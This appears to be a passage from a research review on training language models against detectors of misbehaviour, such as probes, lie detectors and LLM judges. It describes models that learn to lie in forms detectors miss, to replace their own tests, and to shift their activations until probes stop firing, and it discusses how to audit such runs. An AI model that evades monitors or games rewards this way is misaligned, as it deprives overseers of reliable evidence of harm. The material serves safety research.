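Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. When a judge rated direct rewrites from 1 to 10, those that added an attribute averaged 9.38 and those that removed one averaged 7.97. A more guided procedure narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 and 9.32. The ratings measure overall quality, so they don't prove that the unwanted changes differ, but a developer should check rewrites in both directions.

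The second assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the harm is present. This assumption is a serious problem here, because a model often evades a detector by finding a form in which harm barely affects the score. Take the classifier from the last section, which flags 90% of plain lies, 20% of technical lies and no true answers. Suppose the rewriter turns technical language into plain language whenever it corrects a lie. The first rewrite of a technical lie is then a plain truth, which the classifier never flags, and the second is a plain lie, which it flags 90% of the time. RATE therefore gives a sensitivity of 90 points, although the classifier catches only 20% of the lies the model actually tells. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have given the correct figure of 20 points.

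Developers can detect the problem by comparing the second rewrites with the originals. Both are supposed to contain the same harm in the same form, so if the classifier flags 20% of one set and 90% of the other, the rewriter has changed something that affects the classifier. Reber and colleagues use the same comparison to show that rewrites are imperfect. In this setting, the gap also shows that a change of wording raised detection by 70 points.

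The test depends on someone judging that the rewrites are good, and Reber and colleagues say there is no ground truth for that judgement. The rewritten text also comes from a different model, which is a problem for probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a probe trained on text from other models could wrongly flag more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers when they set it to catch nearly all lies. A probe may therefore respond differently to another model's rewrite than to the same change in the probed model's own words.

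### Scoring checkpoints with a held-out detector

The first three tests all need people to label or inspect outputs. A test with a held-out detector, one that plays no part in training, needs almost no such work, so developers can run it throughout training. They save copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints, have each one answer the same prompts, and score the answers with both the held-out detector and the detector used in training. If the training detector's scores fall much faster than the held-out detector's, the model has probably learned something specific to the training detector.

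The held-out detector doesn't have to be very accurate, but its sensitivity must stay the same while the model changes. Suppose it catches 60% of harmful outputs of every type and raises no false alarms. It flags 24% of outputs before training and 18% afterwards, a fall of one quarter, which matches the fall in harm. The trained-against detector's reading fell by five sixths.

A second detector can reliably reveal that a model has learned to evade the first only if the two detectors' errors are independent. Training favours harmful outputs that the first detector misses. If the second detector is no more likely than usual to miss those outputs, this selection doesn't affect it. If it has the same blind spot, catching 90% of the old kind of harm and 10% of the new kind, its reading will also fall from 36% to 6%, and the developers will wrongly take the agreement as confirmation that harm has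 fallen. Disagreement between the detectors is therefore stronger evidence than agreement, though a change in style could also cause disagreement by producing false alarms.

Labelled harmful outputs from before training allow a rough check of whether two detectors' errors are independent. If one detector misses 10% of these outputs and the other misses 40%, independent errors would make both miss the same output about 4% of the time. A figure near 10% would mean that the second detector misses almost everything the first one does. But this check covers only the harms that the model produced before training. Wong and colleagues found that judges a policy had never trained against still lost much of their accuracy on its outputs, so errors that look independent at the start may not stay that way.

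The developers also have to avoid using the held-out detector to choose a checkpoint. If they save 50 checkpoints and release the one with the lowest score on that detector, they have selected for the detector's errors too, and they need a third detector or a new audit to check the result.

### Training parallel arms

None of these tests shows what the penalty did. The audit found that harm fell from 40% to 30% during training, but training also rewarded the model for other things. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, training on a cheap labeller's preferences without a lie detector can increase undetected deception, because the policy learns to exploit the labeller. If harm would have risen to 50% without the penalty, the penalty reduced it by 20 percentage points, twice the drop the audit found. If harm would have fallen to 25% without the penalty, the penalty increased it by 5 points.

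To find out, the developers train several groups of models, or *arms*, from the same starting point. They assign random seeds to the arms by lot, change one thing between arms, and audit the outputs of every run. A seed determines such things as the order of the training data. The results might look like this:

| Source of the penalty | Average harm after training |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 50% |
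| The detector | 30% |
| True labels | 5% |
| True labels with random errors | 8% |

The first two rows give the average effect of the penalty, a reduction of 20 points. The third row shows what a perfect detector would have achieved. In the fourth arm, the developers randomly flip enough labels to match the detector's accuracy before training. A model can't learn to exploit these errors, because they follow no pattern. The 22-point gap between this arm and the detector's arm therefore measures how much worse the result is when a model can learn to find the errors.

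Wong and colleagues used arms like these in their experiments on reward hacking, training ten models per condition. Their controls included training without a monitor, training with the loophole removed, true labels, and true labels with random errors that lowered their accuracy to 90%, 70% or 50%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports on reward hacking state the number of independent runs and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

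Each arm needs several runs because runs that start alike can end very differently. An average of 30% harm could come from six runs with 5% and four with about 67%, so that no model resembles the average. With only three runs in each of two arms, the strongest possible result is that every run with the penalty has less harm than every run without it. If the penalty had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in 20. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained three seeds for most of their main conditions but only one for their largest model, so their figures for that model deserve more caution.

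The comparison also assumes that the arms differ only in the penalty and don't affect one another. The arms would affect one another if developers refitted one detector on outputs from all of them. Keeping the penalty as the only difference is harder, because a model with an extra penalty may also move further from its starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing models of different sizes, so they adjusted a coefficient during training to keep every model at about the same statistical distance from its reference model. Developers could do the same across arms to measure the penalty's effect at a fixed distance, though this may differ from its effect in ordinary training.

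### Average effects and claims about one run

Developers often want to make claims such as "this model would have been honest if we hadn't penalised it," which are more specific than parallel arms can support. The average effect that parallel arms estimate is *interventional*. It compares the harm under do(penalty on) with the harm under do(penalty off), over all the runs that might have happened. The claim about this model is *counterfactual*. In the structural causal models of Everitt and colleagues, it concerns the potential response to do(penalty off) with the exogenous variables fixed at their values in this run.

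Suppose four runs in ten turn out badly with the penalty, and six in ten without it. The penalty may have rescued two runs in ten and harmed none, or it may have rescued six and ruined the four that would have gone well. As in the pneumonia trial, both possibilities fit the results. For a run that turned out badly with the penalty, the probability that it would have gone well without it could be anything from 0 to 100%. More runs would make the estimates of the two rates more precise, but they wouldn't narrow this range.

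Developers can repeat a training run, as with the simulators that Farquhar and colleagues discuss. They restore the starting weights, data order and seed, then switch off the penalty. If the computation is exactly reproducible, the repeated run gives the program's potential response.

But that result may depend on details that nobody cares about. Suppose that at some step the model chooses between three answers with these probabilities:

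| Answer | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Plain lie | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Technical lie | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The software assigns each answer a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, then draws a random number in that interval to pick one. In a program that puts truth first, truth occupies 0 to 0.5 with the penalty and 0 to 0.4 without it, so 80% of the draws that give a truthful answer with the penalty would also give one without it. In a program that puts the plain lie first, truth occupies 0.1 to 0.6 with the penalty and 0.5 to 0.9 without it, so only 20% would. Both programs give every answer the same probability in every arm, so no randomised experiment on their outputs can distinguish them, even though they differ in what a particular run would have done.

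The plant's equations include no chance, so there is only one answer to what today's reading would have been with a clean sensor. A language model's training run involves many random choices, and once an answer differs between the actual and counterfactual runs, the model trains on different text in each. To make the single-run claim, developers therefore need a causal model that specifies how chance enters, and a reason to think that this part of the model is right.

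Most practical decisions don't require the stronger claim. Developers who worry about one particular run can restore a checkpoint and continue training from it many times with different random seeds, using the penalty in half of the continuations. Comparing the two halves gives the penalty's average effect over continuations of that run from the checkpoint onwards, which is enough to decide whether to keep the penalty for the rest of training.

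Testing a remedy only on repeated seeds can also make it look more robust than it is. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three runs and used it as a monitor in repeats of those runs with the same seeds, where they found no representation drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the same probe's scores drifted substantially.

### An order of use when labels are scarce

Developers should run the held-out detector first, because it takes almost no extra resources and can give them reason to suspect tampering during training. For a probe, they can measure representation drift at the same time. Neither result shows how much harm remains.

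Developers should first label outputs from the trained model, mostly ones that the detector passed. In the example, the detector passes 94% of outputs, and about a quarter of those are harmful. Labelling only flagged outputs would miss all of these harmful outputs. Developers can label the original model's outputs later, since they can generate more at any time and may already have labels from building the detector.

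Stratified sampling can reduce the number of these labels that developers need. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the method for harmful comments on online platforms. A classifier sorts the comments into groups by score, people label a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights each group by its size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people make the final decisions. Suppose a held-out detector divides the trained model's outputs into two equal halves, with harm in 50% of one and 10% of the other. Then 81 labels, split almost evenly between the halves, give about the same precision as 100 from a simple random sample.

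If harm is very rare, even this may find too few examples. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses importance sampling for rare categories, choosing some items more often than others and correcting for this in the estimate. When a model has been trained to evade detection, the scores that guide the sampling may be lowest exactly where the harm is. Every output should therefore have a reasonable chance of being selected, or one harmful output with a low score will dominate the estimate.

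A cheap judge can also supplement the human labels. Fiedler tests a method called PPI++, in which developers start from the human estimate and adjust it by the difference between the judge's harm rates on a large sample and on the labelled one. Suppose people find harm in 27% of 100 outputs, and the judge finds it in 20% of the same outputs and in 23% of 5,000 others. With full weight on the judge, the estimate rises by 3 points to 30%. Because the labelled outputs have to come from the model under test, the method is less vulnerable than reusing an old calibration.

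If the audit finds that the detector now misses much of the harm, the developers can first sort the harmful outputs they already have by type, which takes some reading but no new sample. Next, they can rewrite outputs of only those types where the cause is still unclear. A few dozen may be enough to show that a change of wording restores the detector's response. Parallel arms come last because every run needs computing time and its own audit. They are worth running when the developers have to decide whether to use the penalty again, but they aren't needed if the only decision is whether to release this model, because the audit already measures the harm in its outputs.

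## What training runs against detectors have shown

Training against a detector sometimes reduces the harm and sometimes only lowers the detector's reading. Four sets of experiments give some idea of when each happens, because the researchers let a detector or a flawed test influence training and measured the harm in another way. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector. Wong and colleagues, and Zhou and Tao (2026) in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, used detectors of reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a loophole without doing the task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used an incomplete set of tests in place of a detector. They rewarded programs for passing those tests and measured the harm with a complete set.

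| | Main model | Harm | Independent measure | Used in training | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Answers that contradict the context | GPT-4o as judge | Probe | At least 2 per setting |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Programs that replace their own tests; agreeing with patients' wrong diagnoses; false facts in biographies | Original tests; physicians' answers; Wikipedia | Probe or language-model judge | 10 per setting |
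| Zhou and Tao | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Programs that pass the visible test and fail a hidden one | Hidden tests | Probe or one of two scores based on the model's reasoning | 3 per detector |
| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | Programs that pass the incomplete tests and fail the complete ones | Complete tests | Incomplete tests | Several branches from one checkpoint |

These measures of harm also make errors. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91% of Cundy and Gleave's answers, and the model that graded medical answers agreed with people on 96% of a sample of 50. Zhou and Tao used only two hidden tests per problem, so a program could pass both without solving the general task.

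### Accuracy before training

Cundy and Gleave's data set, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. In one, an assistant is told in its instructions that a faulty filter showed unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the example includes a truthful answer and a denial. Cundy and Gleave trained the lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. They varied the share of lies the detector caught by moving its threshold, and kept everything else the same. False alarms didn't affect the rewards, because a truthful answer earned 1 point whether or not the detector flagged it.

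They then trained models with two algorithms. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model fitted to the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the data set instead of from its own answers. Under GRPO, lying rose sharply once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reaching more than 85% of answers. Under DPO, lying rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

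We can compare each policy with the labels it learned from. The simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. We get 12% by applying Cundy and Gleave's formula to their stated payoffs, though they report 5%. We used these rates to calculate the third column of the table for three policies whose lying Cundy and Gleave measured on 100 prompts.

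| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught before training | Pairs in which the labels favoured the lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the second row, the truthful response was labelled as better in most pairs, but the policy lied almost every time. A lie gets more reward on average than the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies of that kind, so the policy must have moved to lies that the detector caught far less than 57% of the time. The detector's average sensitivity on the original lies did not indicate that this would happen.

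Only the detector's threshold changed between runs of the same algorithm, which supports the claim that a more sensitive detector causes less lying under GRPO. The main comparison doesn't include a run with the detector switched off, so it shows the effect of improving a detector but not of having one. Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the algorithms to exploration, because a GRPO model can discover which of its own answers get the highest reward. This is plausible, but GRPO also uses a reward model, which DPO does not, and a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying. The labellers were simulated, and the data set has no measure of how useful an answer is.

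Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger models and saw the bad outcome again. One of the trained policies gave deceptive answers most of the time.

Wong and colleagues' coding task tests more directly whether the number of a detector's errors matters or their pattern. Their model earned 3 points for a program that passed its tests and half a point for one that compiled, but a program could also replace the tests with its own. Without a detector, all ten runs eventually produced more hacks than correct programs. With a penalty from a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still did. The simulated detectors with random errors, at 90% and 70% accuracy, did at least as well as the probe and the judge, even though the probe and the judge were equally or more accurate before training.

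Wong and colleagues explain part of this by comparing expected rewards. The penalty was 3 points. With a 90% accurate detector, a hack was worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a false alarm 10% of the time, was worth about 1.25. In general, if the model solves a share q of the problems and the detector is right with probability a, an honest attempt is worth more than a hack when

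$$0.5 + 3q - 3(1-a) > 3.5 - 3a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a > 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

The detector must be at least 82.5% accurate for a model that solves 35% of the problems, but only 75% accurate for one that solves half.

This suggests that easier problems should help, and they did. They also helped without any detector, where the formula doesn't apply because a successful hack always earns full marks. On the easiest data set, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, compared with all of them on the hardest, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues suspect that frequent correct answers early in training leave the model less to gain from a hack. The formula also fails to explain why the 70% detector did no worse than the realistic detectors, because it predicts that hacking would still be the better choice with the 70% detector.

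With ten runs per arm, the comparison is good evidence that errors a model can learn to find do more damage than random ones, at least for this model and task. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the arms match in overall accuracy but not in their proportions of missed hacks and false alarms.

Four language-model judges scored about the same on a fixed set of examples before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The policies trained with them also solved more problems afterwards, 19.4% with GLM 5.1 compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict improved one judge and worsened another.

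### How hard the penalty pushes

A stronger penalty gives the model more reason both to stop causing harm and to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues measured penalty strength by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. Across their settings, stronger penalties went with fewer hacking runs (a correlation of −0.65). When the detector was a probe, stronger penalties also went with more representation drift, though this link was weaker (−0.24). Under light penalties, the models hacked despite the lost reward.

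At the other extreme, Wong and colleagues doubled the weight of a penalty proportional to the detector's score. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems almost entirely. They count these runs as failures, along with the runs where the model hacked, which is sensible because the detector's designers didn't want a score of zero on useless programs.

In the probe runs, the models first learned hacks that the probe already missed when it read the original model's activations. Their own activations changed in ways that made the probe miss more, but only after hacking was common. In the terms used for the plant, the policy began by gaming the probe and later tampered with it. Someone auditing the model at the end of training would find both and could easily blame the tampering for a failure that began with gaming.

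Regularisation limits how far a policy can go in either direction. In Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs, a separate penalty discouraged the model from moving away from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak KL penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. A KL penalty works only if the starting point is good, as does the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for departing from a base policy. Cundy and Gleave began with models whose developers had already trained them to be honest. They doubt that large KL penalties are practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller ones.

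Developers can also *screen* answers, leaving flagged ones out of training instead of penalising them, but undetected hacks still earn reward. Wong and colleagues found no representation drift when screening with probes, though some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with language-model judges brought no benefit.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier version of the coding experiment by the same researchers, seemed to favour penalties over screening. The model hacked in none of the three runs with a probe penalty, but in one of the three with probe screening. Even screening with perfect labels left hacking in 0.9% of answers, because attempts that didn't meet the definition of hacking stayed in the training data and grew more common.

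The earlier and later results on probe penalties may differ because the probes were trained on different data. Wong and colleagues had trained the earlier probe on examples of the loophole it was meant to detect, while the later one learned from other data sets. When they went back to using examples of the same loophole, the probe penalty again suppressed hacking. The earlier runs were also half as long as the later ones. The experiments suggest that a probe penalty can work when developers already have examples of the harm that training will produce, which they often won't.

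### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In the medical task, each patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer, and half reward for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. In the biography task, it earned reward for detail, accuracy and quality, and learned to add detail at the expense of truth.

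The researchers lowered the detectors' thresholds and used easier problems. They also replaced the judge with a more capable one and used screening for the probe. The table shows how much hacking fell compared with training without a detector.

| Task | Detector | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical answers | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
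| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved detectors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with a 1.2-point loss in performance for the probe and no loss for the judge. The biography probe remained poor, catching 68% of the false statements in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack.

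Wong and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time, which supports causal claims about each. A lower threshold and a better judge were essential for the biographies. Screening and easier problems slightly worsened the biography probe's results, so the recommendations from the coding task don't apply everywhere. In a conference abstract, they reported that their designs cut hacking rates from 70–100% to 0%. In the full paper, they claimed only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none removed it fully without affecting performance.

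### Equal readings with different amounts of harm

The plant's sensor reads 2 whether the controller repairs the pipe or covers the sensor. Zhou and Tao found the same ambiguity in a real training run. Their model wrote its reasoning and then a short program, and it was rewarded if the program passed one visible test. Two of their three detectors estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, on the theory that a shortcut takes little thought. One made this estimate at five points in the reasoning and the other at one. The third was a probe. Before training, all three had passed the same check, with a 73% to 78% chance of ranking a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest program.

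The table gives the share of 128 final programs that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. The runs in each row differed only in their random seed.

| Detector | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point score | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| One-point score | 93% | 13% | 9% |
| Probe | 95% | 97% | 96% |

In all six runs with the first two detectors, the median reading at the end was exactly zero, so a developer with only that figure couldn't tell the run with 9% hacking from the one with 94%. The average reading was no more reliable, since for the one-point score it was lower in the run where the model hacked than in the two where it mostly didn't.

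The probe failed because the training software read it at the wrong position. Zhou and Tao had checked it at the end of the program, but the software read it after an extra question and answer that followed, where its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. The intended-range test would catch this mistake before training, since known hacks would also score zero.

Three runs per detector are enough to show that a zero reading can go with very different amounts of harm, but too few to show whether the penalties helped. We can treat the three probe runs as unmonitored, since their penalty was always near zero, and group them with the single run without a detector, which hacked in 98% of programs. None of these four runs avoided the worst outcome, while three of the six runs with the other two detectors did. If the penalties made no difference, all three runs that avoided it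 would be among those six by chance one time in six. The low-hacking runs might also have become worse if training had continued past step 120.

The reverse case occurred in Wong and colleagues' runs with a probe trained on the same loophole. On new seeds, hacking stayed low, but the probe's score for identical text dropped by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tracking view, these runs are successes because there was little harm. On the intended-range view, a drop that large could well be tampering, and the drop would matter if the model later began to hack.

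### Detectors that stayed out of training

Developers who distrust the training detector can use one that the model never trained against, provided the two don't fail on the same outputs. Wong and colleagues tested this on three coding runs with a penalty from the Qwen3 235B judge. That judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, while three judges not used in training lost 34%, 33% and 30%. The sizes of these drops are quite uncertain, but their 95% intervals all lie between 12% and 51%.

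The other judges' accuracy fell 70% to 79% as much as that of the judge used in training. It would not have fallen if the judges' errors had been independent within each kind of hack and the mix of hacks had stayed the same. In the plant, this is like putting a second sensor so close to the first that one cover fits over both. All four judges were language models with the same instructions, so shared weaknesses aren't surprising. Wong and colleagues say that stronger judges or better instructions might reduce the effect.

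The result doesn't prove that the penalty caused the whole drop in accuracy. A model that learns to hack produces programs unlike those in the original test set, and every judge might find these harder to classify even if no judge had influenced training. To test this, the researchers could use the same held-out judges to score hacks from unmonitored runs. An equal drop in accuracy there would suggest that the new hacks were responsible, while no drop would point to the penalty. Either way, a developer who relied on a held-out judge's accuracy before training would overestimate how many hacks it catches afterwards.

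A detector can still be useful after training lowers its scores for harmful outputs. In Cundy and Gleave's run with 93% lies, nearly all the answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers do. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms. A developer can therefore sometimes restore a held-out detector by choosing a new threshold after training. This requires fresh labels, and it can't help if the scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlap completely.

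### When the harm falls and the ability remains

Beigi and colleagues used incomplete tests with three known loopholes as a reward. During training, the share of programs that passed these tests rose to 86%. The share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while hacks rose to about 65%.

At each checkpoint, the researchers also asked the model three questions about each program in a fixed set of hacked programs. The questions were whether the program did the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and what could explain any difference. Other language models graded the replies. We call the share of programs on which the model did well on all three questions its *recognition rate*. Because the set was fixed, a rise in this rate reflects a change in the model rather than in the programs it writes.

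At step 180, when the recognition rate was 74% and about 40% of programs contained hacks, they copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the recognition rate stayed above 70%. After 80 steps, they returned one copy to the incomplete tests, and hacking passed 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. When the reward was a random number, hacking also fell, but the recognition rate fell too, towards 15%.

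Because every branch started from the same checkpoint, there is convincing evidence that switching to the complete tests reduced the hacking in this run. An auditor would have been right to report that only 3% of programs were hacks, but that finding would have applied only to the reward in force. It would not have shown what the model would do under a different reward.

It is less certain that the surviving recognition caused the quick relapse, because the model had already trained on those tests for 180 steps before the second exposure, and that training may have changed it in other ways. Returning the copy trained on random rewards to the incomplete tests would be a useful comparison, because its recognition rate had fallen.

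Beigi and colleagues provide some more direct evidence. They located directions in the model's activations corresponding to high scores on the three questions, and removed them while the model wrote programs. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. The model's accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator barely changed, from 61% to 59%. However, the intervention also produced more ordinary failures and fewer programs that solved part of the task while passing the incomplete tests. The experiment shows that these directions contribute to hacking, but they may also affect other behavior.

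The recognition rate also predicted later hacking. Among checkpoints with hacks in fewer than 5% of programs, those with a high recognition rate had hacks in an average of 37% of programs 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low recognition rate. Developers could use a measure like this to identify when an audit's good result may not last. The recognition rate was never part of a reward, and there is no reason to expect it to keep predicting hacking if it were.

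### Whether to train against detectors

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train against detectors of misbehaviour or save them for checking the finished model. Those who favour training against them point out that nearly all training relies on imperfect measures of what people want. A human rater is also a detector, and a model can learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. Developers who refuse to train against a probe or a judge may therefore be relying on a worse detector.

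Some experiments provide good evidence for training against detectors. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, models learned to hack in every unmonitored coding run on the standard problems, so training without a penalty was not a safe alternative. A better judge removed nearly all the hacking from the biographies. Cundy and Gleave used a sensitive detector, strong regularisation or DPO to obtain mostly honest models, even though their labellers preferred undetected lies. They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, together with other monitoring that is not used in training.

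Opponents of training against detectors accept that it can reduce harm, but worry that developers will no longer be able to tell whether it did. In Zhou and Tao's runs, the detector read zero at hacking rates of both 9% and 94%. Wong and colleagues' results with held-out judges show that keeping another detector out of training may not solve the problem. Harm that survives training is also likely to be the kind that the detector misses, so developers could get fewer warnings about a more serious fault.

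Suppose only one in five training methods produces an honest model, and a held-out detector passes 90% of honest models and 20% of dishonest ones. If developers discard every model that fails, 53% of those they keep will be honest. If they instead train each model until it passes, and the dishonest ones learn to pass without becoming honest, only 20% will be honest. Under these assumptions, using the detector to select models is much better than training against it. Selection loses most of this advantage if training against another detector has weakened this one. If it now passes 60% of dishonest models, for example, only 27% of the models kept will be honest.

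Supporters reject the assumption that dishonest models never become honest through training, and Cundy and Gleave's results show that it can be false. Which side is right in a given case depends on how often training against the detector changes the behaviour, and on whether developers have another way to measure the harm. When a model writes programs, developers can run more tests and find out with fairly little effort that a penalty has failed. They can also close any loophole they find, and Wong and colleagues stress that monitoring is no substitute for a well-designed task. Developers can do neither when a model lies about things that nobody can check. The case for keeping at least one good detector out of training is much stronger then, because its reading may be their only evidence.

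The experiments can't show how often the two outcomes would occur in the largest models, because they used fairly small models and mostly tested harms that the researchers had chosen in advance and knew how to measure. Larger models might represent lies more clearly, which would make probes more sensitive, but Cundy and Gleave also expect them to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. In their runs with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, they found no clear trend in either direction.
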